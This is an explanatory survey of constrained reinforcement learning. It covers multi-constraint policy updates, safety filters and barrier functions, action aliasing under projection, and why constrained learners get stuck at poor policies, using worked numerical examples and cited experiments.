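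For the car, the weighted averages of $(-2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ lie on the line segment between these points. The shortest is $(0,1)$, with weights of one third and two thirds. The recovery direction is therefore $(0,-1)$, so the car slows down without changing its steering, and both costs fall at the same rate. Correcting only the lane constraint would have made the car steer more firmly, which would have raised the energy cost.

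A second small optimisation problem then finds the step that goes as far as possible in the recovery direction without leaving the trust region or breaking any constraint that the policy currently satisfies. If one of the satisfied constraints blocks that step, the policy has to deviate from the recovery direction. The weighted average of the violated costs still cannot rise in the linear model, but an individual cost can.

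The direction also depends on the units, because LOCU averages the gradients without rescaling them. If an engineer switches lane deviation from metres to centimetres, the two recorded costs still fall at the same rate, so the lane cost in metres falls only a hundredth as fast relative to energy as it did before. The size of each violation does not affect the direction. If the shortest average is zero, as it is for the two opposed speed limits, there is no recovery direction.

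LOCU sacrifices return more readily than the older methods. After a violation, CPO and SDAC keep improving the return if some step in the trust region satisfies every constraint, whereas LOCU takes a recovery step even if a cost is only 0.001 over its limit.

### How LOCU performed

Lim and Yoo trained each method with five seeds. They began with the two-constraint Circle tasks that Yao and colleagues had used, in which the agents are a ball, a car and a drone. LOCU stayed within both limits for all three agents. Among the methods that stayed within both limits, it earned the highest return with the ball and the drone and a competitive return with the car.

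They then made the ball task harder in two tests. One required a higher minimum speed, which leaves fewer feasible policies, and the other added near-copies of the constraints, up to nine in total. LOCU still met every limit, and its return fell by around 21% in both tests. The other methods' returns fell by 26–49% in one test and 13–32% in the other, but they often violated the constraints, which may explain the smaller losses in the second range.

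The next tests used the robots Cassie and Laikago with three constraints: a body tilt of at most 15 degrees, a minimum height, and correct foot timing. The robots started from policies that violated several limits. To compare only the update rules, Lim and Yoo took the policy update from SDAC and kept everything else the same. LOCU and the SDAC update both satisfied all three constraints and had the best returns. With three constraints of similar size, LOCU's added complexity brought no clear benefit over the SDAC update.

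The difference appeared in a harder task that Lim and Yoo designed. Cassie had to walk to a series of goals under six constraints, the same three plus limits on speed, contact with hazards, and energy. At the start, the tilt and height costs were about 30 times their limits, and their gradients were much larger than those for energy and hazards. The SDAC update gave large weights to constraints where the weights had little effect, and almost no weight to those that most needed correction. In exact arithmetic, SDAC's cap prevents large violations from dominating, but the matrix in the calculation still contains the squared lengths of the gradients.

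Poor solver software could also have caused the failure. To check, Lim and Yoo ran the problem through Clarabel, a modern solver for convex problems. Recovery improved somewhat, but the pattern was similar, and Clarabel flagged only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate. They conclude that the problem's severe ill-conditioning caused the failure, not the solver. When Clarabel worked in LOCU's reduced coordinates, the results came closest to LOCU's own, though with some violations.

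The low number of flags is good evidence against solver failure but weaker evidence for ill-conditioning, because a solver can solve a badly posed problem accurately without raising a flag. During recovery, the full Clarabel version also minimised the total violation of all constraints, while the reduced version minimised only the current violations and protected the constraints already satisfied. Some of the improvement may come from this difference rather than from the coordinates.

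LOCU also handled redundant constraints well in this task. Lim and Yoo added two looser copies of every constraint, which made 18 in total without changing which policies were feasible. LOCU maintained its return and ended within all the limits. In the last fifth of training, an average of only 4.9 constraints remained after screening, and the reduced problem had about three dimensions. Extra constraints can add little training time. In a version of Circle that processed constraints in parallel, training took 10 minutes 19 seconds with 6 constraints and 10 minutes 44 seconds with 15.

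Tests of LOCU's separate parts give less support to Löwdin's method in particular. Without the orthogonal directions, LOCU learned more slowly than a version of CPO that recovers by adding up the gradients of the violated constraints. When screening and grouping were also removed, some runs ended with less than half of LOCU's return. But the version without orthogonal directions kept the same round trust region, which is the wrong shape for directions that aren't perpendicular. A fairer test replaced Löwdin's method with Gram–Schmidt and added noise to the observations. Gram–Schmidt generally did better than Löwdin's method when it took the constraints in their original order, and worse in random or reverse order. The original order put the loosest constraints last, where the accumulated errors did the least damage. Löwdin's method is therefore a sensible default when it isn't known which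 constraints matter most, but Gram–Schmidt with a good order can beat it.

Lim and Yoo ran all these comparisons themselves. They wrote the code for one competing method, PCRPO, because they found no official version, and they chose the limits of the six-constraint task after pilot runs. They did not run PCPO, so their argument against repeated projection is geometric, not experimental. They also state that LOCU has no guarantee of global convergence. It solves each local problem more reliably, but a series of good local steps can still lead to a policy much worse than the best feasible one.

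## Can the constraints be enforced on each action instead of on the policy?

All the methods so far change the policy's parameters so that its expected costs stay within their limits. A safety filter instead corrects each action without changing the policy. At every step, the filter checks the policy's action against the limits, and the agent takes the nearest action that meets them. The filter also relies on linear constraints, but it solves for an action with perhaps two entries, whereas CPO solves for thousands of parameters.

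Filters suit limits that apply at every step, but they have no way to represent a limit on an average. The policy that took a costly shortcut on 40% of trips satisfied its expected-cost limit, whereas a filter that blocks the shortcut does so on every trip.

### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for physical systems such as robots and data-centre cooling. Each constraint keeps a measured quantity, such as a temperature, below a limit $C_i$. They call this quantity a safety signal, and they model its next value as linear in the action:

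$$\bar c_i(s')\approx\bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^{\top}a.$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one, and $g_i(s)$ the sensitivity of the signal to each entry of the action. A small neural network learns $g_i$ from recorded steps, so the sensitivity can vary from state to state in complicated ways. For a proposal $a_0$, the filter then solves

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-a_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^{\top}a\le C_i\;\text{ for every } i.$$

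This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If at most one constraint binds at the solution, there is a closed form:

$$\lambda_i=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\bar c_i(s)+g_i^{\top}a_0-C_i}{g_i^{\top}g_i}\Big),\qquad a=a_0-\lambda_jg_j,$$

where $j$ is the constraint with the largest $\lambda_i$. If more can bind, the filter needs a numerical solver or has to try the possible combinations. With ten constraints and exactly two binding, there are 45 pairs to try.

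The closed form can fail with only two constraints. Suppose an agent in the corner between two walls must choose a velocity $(x,y)$ with $x\le0$ and $y-x\le0$, and it proposes $(1,1)$. This violates the first constraint by 1 and just meets the second, so the closed form corrects only the first. It returns $(0,1)$, which violates the second constraint by 1.

Solving for both constraints together gives $(0,0)$, so the agent stands still. The multipliers are 2 and 1. The second multiplier is positive even though the proposed action satisfied the second constraint, because correcting only for the first would violate the second. Projecting onto the two constraints in turn, as PCPO would in parameter space, approaches the same answer, but each pass only halves the remaining violation.

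Dalal and colleagues used the closed form in all four of their main tasks. In two, a ball followed a moving target along a line or inside a cube, and in the other two, a spaceship flew down a corridor or across a diamond-shaped arena. Over ten seeds per task, the filtered learner never violated a constraint. Penalties for approaching a wall did not prevent violations at any of the six distances tested. Only the filtered learner converged in the spaceship tasks, partly because touching a wall ended the episode, so the others rarely got far enough to find the target.

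The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to estimate the sensitivities. Those episodes ended when the agent broke a limit. For a real plant, Dalal and colleagues suggest setting a cautious limit and letting a conservative controller take over when the system reaches it.

They also report that corners caused no trouble, but the ball tasks hardly tested this. The target always stayed at least 0.2 from every wall, and the filter was set to keep the ball 0.1 away, so a trained agent had little reason to move the ball into a corner. They suggest merging constraints that can bind together, for example by modelling only the distance to the nearer of two walls. They tried this only on the task with the ball on a line, where the two walls are at opposite ends and their constraints never bind together.

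### Barrier functions, and merging several into one

A control barrier function $h$ measures how far the system is from breaking a limit. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter restricts how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and $\alpha(0)=0$. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from a wall in metres and let $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. At 2 metres the robot may approach at 1 metre per second, at 1 metre it may approach at half that speed, and at the wall it may not approach at all. A robot that starts on the safe side therefore stays there.

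Many cars, drones and robot arms follow equations of the form $\dot s=f(s)+G(s)u$, where $u$ is the action. The rate $dh/dt$ is then linear in $u$, so the filter's constraint is exact as long as $f$ and $G$ are correct and the filter acts continuously. With several limits, the filter still has to solve a quadratic programme with several constraints.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, regain a closed form by merging $I$ barrier functions into one:

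$$h=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_{i=1}^{I}e^{-\kappa h_i},\qquad \min_i h_i-\frac{\ln I}{\kappa}\;\le\;h\;\le\;\min_i h_i.$$

The composite is a smooth version of the smallest $h_i$. It never exceeds that minimum, so keeping $h\ge0$ satisfies every original constraint. Its gradient is a weighted average of the original gradients, with weights $e^{-\kappa(h_i-h)}$ that favour the constraints closest to violation. If $u_0$ is the proposal and $b=G^{\top}\nabla h$, the corrected action is

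$$u=u_0+\max\Big(0,\;-\frac{\nabla h^{\top}f+b^{\top}u_0+\alpha(h)}{b^{\top}b}\Big)\,b,$$

with no correction where $b=0$.

The smoothing makes the filter more cautious. Wang and colleagues used $\kappa=2$, so the composite can be up to 0.55 below the smallest $h_i$ with three constraints and up to 1.7 below it with 30. The filter can therefore block a passable gap. Their barrier for an obstacle is the squared distance from its centre minus the squared safe radius. For two obstacles of radius 1 with a gap of 0.28 between them, both barriers equal 0.3 at the midpoint, but the composite is about −0.05. A larger $\kappa$ reopens the gap, but the correction then changes more sharply when the nearest obstacle changes.

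In the study's simulation, an agent had to reach a goal among three obstacles. All barrier values stayed positive over 1,000 training episodes, and 200 test runs were also safe. The study also compared the average solving time per step with that of two solvers that handle the constraints separately and let gradients pass through the solution.

| Constraints | Composite formula | Batched quadratic solver | General convex solver |
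|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 s | 0.13 s | 0.84 s |
| 10 | 0.024 s | 0.25 s | 1.45 s |
| 30 | 0.043 s | 0.40 s | 2.26 s |

The formula was 7 to 10 times as fast as the batched solver and around 50 times as fast as the general one. The comparison measured time but not return, so it doesn't show how much the extra caution reduces reward.

### Standing still for good

In the corner example, an agent that keeps proposing $(1,1)$ never moves again. The composite doesn't change this. With $\kappa=2$, it stops a robot in the same corner slightly earlier, at the point where the weights on the two walls are two thirds and one third, the same ratio as the exact multipliers.

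Such points can also attract a system from a distance. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) studies a common controller that combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function $V$, a measure of distance from the goal that should keep decreasing. The controller must always satisfy the barrier constraint, but it may relax the requirement that $V$ decrease if the two conflict.

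An agent that chooses its velocity directly can come to a standstill on the edge of an obstacle where the gradients of $V$ and $h$ are parallel, which means that the goal lies straight behind the obstacle as measured by $V$. Whether the agent gets stuck there depends on the curvature of $V$. In the paper's example, the goal is at $(0,0)$, a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at $(0,3)$, and $V=\tfrac12(6x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which penalises sideways distance heavily. At the top of the obstacle, $(0,4.5)$, $V$ is 10.1. The agent stays there because getting round the side would take it through points where $V$ is 12.2. If $V$ weighted both directions equally, it would decrease all the way round the obstacle, and the slightest nudge would send the agent past.

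Reis and colleagues prove that such a point is stable if $H_V-cH_h$ is positive definite, where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives of $V$ and $h$, and $c$ is the ratio of their gradients. Their example doesn't meet this condition, because the difference is $6-3=3$ sideways but $1-3=-2$ straight towards the obstacle. The point is still stable because the barrier constraint controls movement towards and away from the obstacle, so only the sideways direction matters.

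Their remedy rotates $V$ about the goal whenever the agent nears an obstacle, which keeps the two gradients from lining up. They prove that this removes the standstill points on the edge of a convex barrier function's safe set if the action can push the system in every direction. In simulation, trajectories that had ended at the top of the obstacle now reached the goal. A later paper, *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021), locates all the standstill points for systems of the form $\dot s=f(s)+G(s)u$ and proposes another modified quadratic programme.

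### When many proposals lead to one action

Unlike these fixed controllers, a learner could discover that it should propose a different action near the obstacle, but the filter can remove the information it needs to do so. In the corner example, the filter changes every proposal in a 135-degree wedge to $(0,0)$, including $(1,1)$, $(3,0.5)$ and $(-1,2)$. These proposals all earn the same reward, so small changes to them look neither better nor worse to the learner.

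In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and compare two ways of training with a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. The learner trains a critic, a network that estimates the return from each proposed action, and adjusts the policy along the critic's slope. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for all proposals that lead to the same action, so its slope across them is zero. An inaccurate critic may still have some slope there, which can accidentally help.

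The second way treats the filter as the policy's last layer and differentiates through it. The critic then evaluates only permitted actions, but the filter's derivative is zero in the direction of the correction, however accurate the critic is. Each additional binding constraint can remove another direction. A two-dimensional action keeps one useful direction when one constraint binds, and none in the corner where two bind. A composite constraint removes only one direction however many limits it merges, so it has an advantage besides speed.

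The best achievable return is the same whether or not the learner differentiates through the filter, but training can differ. Markgraf and colleagues tested both approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a household energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs each. With a deterministic policy, differentiating through the filter was slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several runs failed to converge. With a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values, the two approaches give identical updates.

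The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the corrected action. With a weight of 1, the penalty in the corner is 2 for the proposal $(1,1)$ and 0.5 for $(0.5,0.5)$, so the learner has a gradient again. If the filter is part of the environment, the penalty is subtracted from the reward. If the filter is part of the policy, the penalty can go directly into the policy's loss, but it then moves proposals only as far as the boundary of the permitted set. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future penalties, which can move proposals into the interior.

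With these additions, differentiating through the filter did at least as well as the penalised environment in all four tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the filter method, because its result is the better of two additions, each at the best of four penalty weights, while the environment version had only one addition. Differentiating through the filter also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. In the navigation task, where the best actions lie close to the obstacles, the additions slightly reduced the return of the learner with a random policy.

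### Training through the filter and the simulator

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, differentiate through the simulator as well, so the policy gets an exact gradient of the simulated reward. A missing gradient direction is then more serious, because there is less noise to move a stuck policy. They compare projection to the nearest safe action with a ray mask, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set. If the possible actions run from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.4 to 0.4, the ray mask multiplies every action by 0.4. Different proposals always lead to different actions, so the gradient shrinks but never vanishes. The drawback is that the ray mask also changes actions that were already safe, for example from 0.3 to 0.12.

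The table gives the average final return over ten seeds without the stuck runs, whose number is in brackets. Higher is better.

| Task | No filter in training | Nearest safe action | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 (0) |
| Quadrotor | −157 (0) | −333 (0) | −251 (0) |
| Energy system | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

Both filters reduced the return on the quadrotor, and projection reduced it more, as the theory predicts when the best action is safe. With the distance penalty added, projection matched unfiltered training. The pendulum has a one-dimensional action, so projection removes the whole gradient. But two runs got stuck with projection and one got stuck without a filter, which is weak evidence of harm.

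The ray mask's large gain on the energy system depends on the learning algorithm. With PPO, which doesn't differentiate through the simulator, the ray mask scored −339,006 and projection scored −2,293. Walter and colleagues suggest that the best actions in this task often lie on the boundary of the safe set. On the pendulum, training took about five times as long with projection as without a filter, and about ten times as long with the ray mask.

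### What the guarantee depends on

A filter is only as reliable as its model of how actions affect the constraints. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, object that safety layers and barrier functions require a model of the robot's dynamics, which reinforcement learning usually lacks. Dalal and colleagues learn a model from data, but their method does not bound the model's errors. Walter and colleagues include a set of possible disturbances in their model so that it encloses the real dynamics, and their guarantee holds as long as the real disturbances stay within that set.

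The model also has to predict far enough ahead. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has a filter that checks its predicted position 0.1 seconds ahead. The car needs 10 metres to stop. At 3 metres from a wall, every action still leaves it about 2 metres away after 0.1 seconds, so the filter allows them all. At 0.9 metres, full braking shortens the next 1-metre step by only 2.5 centimetres, so no action can prevent a collision.

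Bouvier and colleagues describe this in terms of relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate a constraint before the action appears in it. A limit on position has relative degree 1 if the agent sets its velocity and 2 if it sets its acceleration. Ordinary barrier functions require relative degree 1, though extensions exist for higher degrees. The safety layer's model omits drift, so it predicts that a coasting spaceship will stay where it is. Dalal and colleagues compensated by starting the corrections 0.05 from the wall in a corridor of width 1. This margin was enough for their spaceship but would be too small for a faster one.

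A full guarantee therefore needs a controlled-invariant set, which is a set of safe states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. For the car, this set contains only states in which the wall is at least the braking distance away. The system must start in the set, and the motors must be able to deliver the corrected action. Wang and colleagues leave explicit limits on the action to future work.

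If the filter uses the largest such set and changes an action only when that action would leave it, every safe policy remains available, so filtering need not reduce the best return that a safe policy can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such a filter, a learner within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the return of the best policy that never fails. In the paper's tests on standard safety tasks, filtered learners had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the return of unfiltered ones.

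The theorem does not ensure that a learner finds that policy. The learning algorithm keeps whatever convergence guarantee it already has, and gradient methods with neural networks generally have no guarantee of reaching the global optimum. The largest safe set is also hard to compute, so practical filters often use a smaller convex set inside it. Walter and colleagues give the example of symmetric sets near an obstacle, which must shrink on the far side as much as on the near side. A smaller set can still guarantee safety if it is itself controlled-invariant, but the filter may block actions that the best safe policy needs.

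## Why can a constrained learner settle on a poor policy?

A learner may stop at a policy far worse than the best feasible one for at least four reasons, which need different remedies. The binding constraints may jointly block every improving direction. The safe policies may form separate regions with unsafe ones in between. A learner that begins in violation of its constraints may reach a point where no small step reduces the violation. The learner may also lack data, because a cautious policy never visits the states that would reveal a better one.

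### Two limits that split the safe policies

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and its return is simply $x$. It has to satisfy

$$|x^2+y^2-1|\le0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad |y|\le0.2.$$

The first constraint confines the policy to a ring between two circles of radius about 0.894 and 1.095. The second confines it to a horizontal strip. Each constraint alone leaves a connected set, where a path within the set joins any two policies, but together they leave two separate pieces, one around $(-1,0)$ and the other around $(1,0)$. The best feasible policy is $(1.095,0)$, with a return of about 1.10.

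A learner that starts at $(-1,0)$ raises $x$ until it reaches the inner edge of the ring at $(-0.894,0)$. Small errors in its gradient estimates then push it off the axis, and it slides along the inner edge, which raises its return slightly. It stops where the inner edge meets the strip's boundary, at $y=0.2$ or $y=-0.2$, with a return of $-\sqrt{0.76}\approx-0.87$.

To check the KKT conditions at $(-0.872,0.2)$, write the inner edge as a cost limit, $0.8-x^2-y^2\le0$. Its gradient there is $(1.744,-0.4)$. The gradient of the strip's upper limit is $(0,1)$, and that of the return is $(1,0)$. These balance with positive multipliers:

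$$(1,0)\approx0.57\,(1.744,-0.4)+0.23\,(0,1).$$

A linearised step $(\Delta x,\Delta y)$ must satisfy $\Delta y\le0$ and $1.744\,\Delta x\le0.4\,\Delta y$, so $\Delta x$ cannot be positive. A larger trust region would not help, because the two inequalities exclude every step to the right. The linearisation replaces the inner circle with its tangent, so it treats everything beyond the tangent as unsafe. It predicts that the best policy would exceed the inner limit by 3.5, although that policy meets the limit with 0.4 to spare. Including second derivatives would correct the error here, but only because the ring's formula is exactly quadratic.

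Every path between the two pieces crosses the line $x=0$, where no point is feasible. Crossing at the origin violates the ring constraint by 0.8. Going round the ring violates the strip constraint by at least 0.69. The best compromise crosses at a height of 0.62 and violates both constraints by about 0.42.

The Lagrangian method may cross the gap by accident, because its multipliers take time to grow. Suppose $y$ stays at zero, the inner and outer edges have separate multipliers that start at zero, the policy's step size is 0.2 and $K=0.2$. The learner then passes $x=0$ on its sixth step and eventually settles at the best policy. On the way, it exceeds the inner limit by almost 0.8 and later the outer limit by 2.6. A learner that enforced the limits more closely would have stayed in the worse piece.

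### A trap inside a connected region

A learner can also get stuck when the safe policies are all connected. If we remove the strip's lower limit, so that only $y\le0.2$ remains, the lower half of the ring becomes allowed and joins the two pieces. But $(-0.872,0.2)$ is still a KKT point with the same multipliers, because the removed limit did not bind there.

From $(-1,0)$, the outcome now depends on chance. A learner that drifts upwards from the axis stops at $-0.87$, as before, while one that drifts downwards slides round the bottom of the ring and reaches 1.10. Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can therefore end with very different returns, which an average over seeds would hide.

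In the connected version, the learner can escape by going back through $(-0.894,0)$, which temporarily lowers the return by 0.023 but breaks no limit. In the split version, every continuous path out passes through unsafe policies, so accepting a lower return is not enough. The car that kept to the back streets had the milder problem, as in the connected version, if it could practise merging within its limits, since it only had to accept slower trips for a while.

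### What a convergence theorem promises

For general policy networks, the usual guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, which in a constrained problem means a KKT point. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for an algorithm that, like CPO, builds a small convex problem at every update. The algorithm replaces the return and the cost with simple quadratic functions that have the estimated gradients, averages these functions with those from earlier updates, and moves part of the way towards the solution of the resulting problem. The averaging gradually removes the sampling noise, which remains in CPO because it makes fresh estimates at each update.

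The theorem requires step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, and a return and cost that vary smoothly with the parameters. It also requires that some policy satisfy the limiting approximation of the constraint with some margin. Under these conditions, if a subsequence of the policies converges, its limit is almost surely a stationary point. Yu and colleagues analyse one constraint but state that the result extends directly to several. They do not guarantee safety during training.

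The ring and strip have four KKT points, and the theorem treats them all alike:

| Policy | Binding limits | Multipliers | Return | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.894, 0) | Inner edge | 0.56 | −0.89 | Saddle point |
| (−0.872, 0.2) | Inner edge and strip | 0.57 and 0.23 | −0.87 | Local optimum |
| (−0.872, −0.2) | Inner edge and strip | 0.57 and 0.23 | −0.87 | Local optimum |
| (1.095, 0) | Outer edge | 0.46 | 1.10 | Global optimum |

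Moving along the inner edge in either direction from the saddle point raises the return, so the point is not a local optimum. To first order, however, no permitted step increases the return. Noise will usually dislodge a learner from a saddle point, but the theorem neither assumes nor guarantees this.

Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a linear control problem with 15 state variables, 8 control variables and one constraint. Over 50 repetitions, it reached almost the same final value as the Lagrangian method. It came within 0.02% of the minimum after about 600 updates, while the Lagrangian method needed about 5,500. The agreement suggests that neither method stopped early at an avoidable point. But it is weak evidence of a global optimum, because every run started from the same all-zero controller, and two local methods with the same start could reach the same poor local optimum.

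### Stuck above the limit

A learner that starts with an infeasible policy may never reach a feasible one. Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$, the cost is

$$J_C(\theta)=1+(\theta^2-1)^2+0.3\,\theta,$$

and the limit is 1. At $\theta=-1$ the cost is 0.7, so feasible policies exist. A learner that starts at $\theta=1.5$ and takes small steps to lower the cost stops near $\theta=0.96$, where the cost is 1.29. Any small change from there raises the cost. To reach the feasible policies, the learner would have to let the violation grow from 0.29 to about 1.01 before it could fall.

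This point is an infeasible stationary point, and a recovery step cannot correct it. Yu and colleagues rule it out by assuming that, if the learner starts over its limit, every stationary point of the violation is feasible. They don't need this assumption once the learner has found one feasible policy. They recommend several starting points for difficult cases, though all the runs in their experiment became feasible.

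Recovery can also stall between two violated constraints, as it did for the car with opposed speed limits. At $(0,0.618)$ in the ring-and-strip example, the policy violates both constraints equally, and any change in $y$ that reduces one violation increases the other. But this is only a saddle point of the violation, since a small sideways shift lets the learner reduce both violations in turn. The learner reaches the good piece if it shifts right and the poor one if it shifts left, whatever their returns.

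### How a stricter limit separates safe regions

Separate safe regions also occur in real control problems. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that they can arise in linear systems with adjustable controllers. An obstacle on a road illustrates why. A car can safely steer well to the left or well to the right, but a policy that steers by some fixed amount in between hits the obstacle.

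A learner that must stay safe throughout training usually tightens its constraints to allow for errors in its model, and this can split the set of safe policies into separate parts. If the strip in the example is widened to $|y|\le0.9$, a corridor about 0.006 wide joins the two pieces at the top of the ring, and another joins them at the bottom. A safety margin of 0.004 on each limit closes both corridors. Vignola and colleagues allow for such gaps in their theorem by comparing the learner's final policy only with the best one that a continuous path within the tightened safe set connects to the policies known at the start to be safe. The guarantee can therefore hold even if another part contains a much better policy. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) accepts the same restriction, because finding a policy in a disconnected part would mean running possibly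 unsafe ones.

*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) examines how a stricter safety limit affects different search algorithms. It uses the Styblinski–Tang function, a two-dimensional landscape with four peaks, as both reward and safety measure, with any point below a chosen threshold counted as unsafe. The formula gives peaks of 78.3, 64.2, 64.2 and 50.1. A path from the lowest peak to either neighbour has to drop to 24.8, and a path from either middle peak to the highest has to drop to 39.0. Raising the threshold past 24.8 therefore cuts off the lowest peak, and raising it past 39.0 separates all four.

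The study set the threshold at the 65th and then the 75th percentile of the function's values. At the 65th, three peaks shared a safe region and the fourth was isolated. At the 75th, all four were isolated. The study ran each of six algorithms 20 times, with 100 evaluations per run and known safe starting points in different places. The table lists the algorithms that proved able to find the highest peak when given ten starting points.

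| Starting points near | 65th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest peak | None | None |
| One middle peak | Modified Safe-UCB | None |
| Both middle peaks | Modified Safe-UCB, two evolutionary algorithms | Two evolutionary algorithms |

Modified Safe-UCB fits a statistical model and evaluates the most promising point that it predicts is safe. It reached the highest peak only when a connected safe region led there, and it evaluated many unsafe points on the way. The evolutionary algorithms crossed the gap at the stricter threshold, but the layout of the peaks probably helped them, and few real problems have such a layout. These algorithms combine coordinates from two earlier points. The middle peaks are near $(-2.9,2.7)$ and $(2.7,-2.9)$, so taking the negative coordinate from each gives $(-2.9,-2.9)$, the location of the highest peak.

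Gaps between safe regions do not explain all the failures. At the lower threshold, three other model-based algorithms had a safe route from the middle peaks to the highest one but did not use it. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez attribute the failure of two of them, including the original SafeOpt, to an overestimate of how quickly the function could change, which made them too cautious. One of the evolutionary algorithms also failed to leave the lowest peak. It ignored safety, so the constraint can't have stopped it, but the small number of evaluations may have. The study had one constraint and no reinforcement learning, so it shows clearly how a threshold can split a safe region but is weaker evidence of how often such splits limit a policy network.

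### Too cautious to collect the evidence

If a learner almost never tries an action, its data may contain no evidence that the action would help, even when following the exact gradient would make the action more likely. Suppose a car enters the ring road on one step in a million. A batch of 50,000 steps, one of the sizes used for CPO, contains no such step 95% of the time. The learner then appears to be at a KKT point, although more data would show an improving direction.

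Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed how early accidents can produce this behaviour. Their agent had to cross a small island to a goal without entering the water. It saw a picture of the whole grid, and each episode used one of four layouts. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, and entering the water ended the episode with a penalty. It explored at first but soon learned to expect low returns everywhere. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near its starting position until the episode ended after 100 steps.

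A second agent used the same learning algorithm but also received the distance from its cell to the nearest water. It could tell risky cells from safe ones, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The picture already contained this distance, so the extra input gave the agent no new facts, but it probably helped the agent associate its early accidents with cells near the water. The agent's success also shows that a good policy was available. But adding an input also changes the network's parameters, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out a local optimum in the first agent's network.

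For larger tasks, Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state, and they give its prediction to the policy. The network learns from the trajectories of many earlier policies, not just the current one. Over five seeds on each of four tasks, adding this input made learners safer during training and helped them learn faster. Without it, CPO succeeded in only about 9% of episodes in a driving task. Mani and colleagues also report that CPO settled on not moving when its cost limit was 0.01. A stationary agent collects little useful data, but standing still may also be a true local optimum under such a tight limit, so this result alone doesn't identify the cause.

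### Trapped, or only slow?

A learner near a local optimum can have the same flat learning curve as one that is improving very slowly. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) distinguishes the two cases in a mathematical model with rare rewards and no safety constraints. The useful optimum may compete with a trivial one, in which case the starting point matters. Even when the agent is on course for the useful optimum, convergence can take exponentially long. A curriculum, which trains the agent on easier versions of the task first, can help with both problems, so its success doesn't show which one the agent had.

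In principle, one could distinguish the causes by measuring the gradient at the final policy very accurately and by checking the outcome of training from other starting policies.

| Cause | Accurate gradient at the final policy | What the learner must accept to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Trap in a connected safe region | No improving feasible direction | A temporary loss of return |
| Separate safe regions | No improving feasible direction | Unsafe policies on any continuous path |
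| Infeasible stationary point | No direction that lowers the violation | A temporarily larger violation |
| Missing data | An improving direction appears | More trips to rarely visited states |
| Slow learning | An improving direction remains | More training |

Few recent experiments vary the starting policy under safety constraints. *HASARD* (2025) does so in a set of tasks where agents act on camera images. One agent trained for 300 million steps on the hardest of three levels, while another trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn. Both used PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. On the hardest level, the second agent earned a reward of 18.82 compared with the first agent's 6.65 in one task, and 15.32 compared with 11.46 in another. The first agent had therefore missed much better behaviour that could be learned within the same total number of steps. It might have found that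 behaviour with more training, so the comparison does not establish that it was trapped.

Besides a curriculum, *CRAX* (2026) tests training an agent on the hardest level without constraints, then using the resulting policy as the starting point for a safe algorithm. This would work well in the ring-and-strip example, because an unconstrained learner would go far to the right and then return to the better piece when the limits applied. However, it would be unsafe during training. Starting from an unconstrained policy helped in Walker Pathway but not in Humanoid Height, where the curriculum did help. Neither approach improved on direct training in Point Goal. The starting policy therefore matters in some tasks, but no single explanation covers all of them.

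*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) reports a similar result for drone flight without a formal cost limit. Training a drone to fly through a series of narrow gaps could fail when the gaps were close together or at very different angles. In one example, training converged quickly when it started from a network that had learned a slightly easier track, though finding a suitable easier track took trial and error. The harder tracks were difficult both because fewer policies succeeded and because the learner had worse reference flights to learn from.

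A known optimum allows a more direct comparison. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles to a target, requiring a minimum probability of safe arrival. They first used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the trip, to find a nearly optimal policy on a fine grid of states. When they applied reinforcement learning to the same problem, the learner missed a narrow slit between obstacles that the better policy used. They interpret the learner's policy as a local optimum. The comparison shows that the learner fell short, but it could also have done so because it rarely sampled the slit. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the learning scheme may explain its cautious routes.

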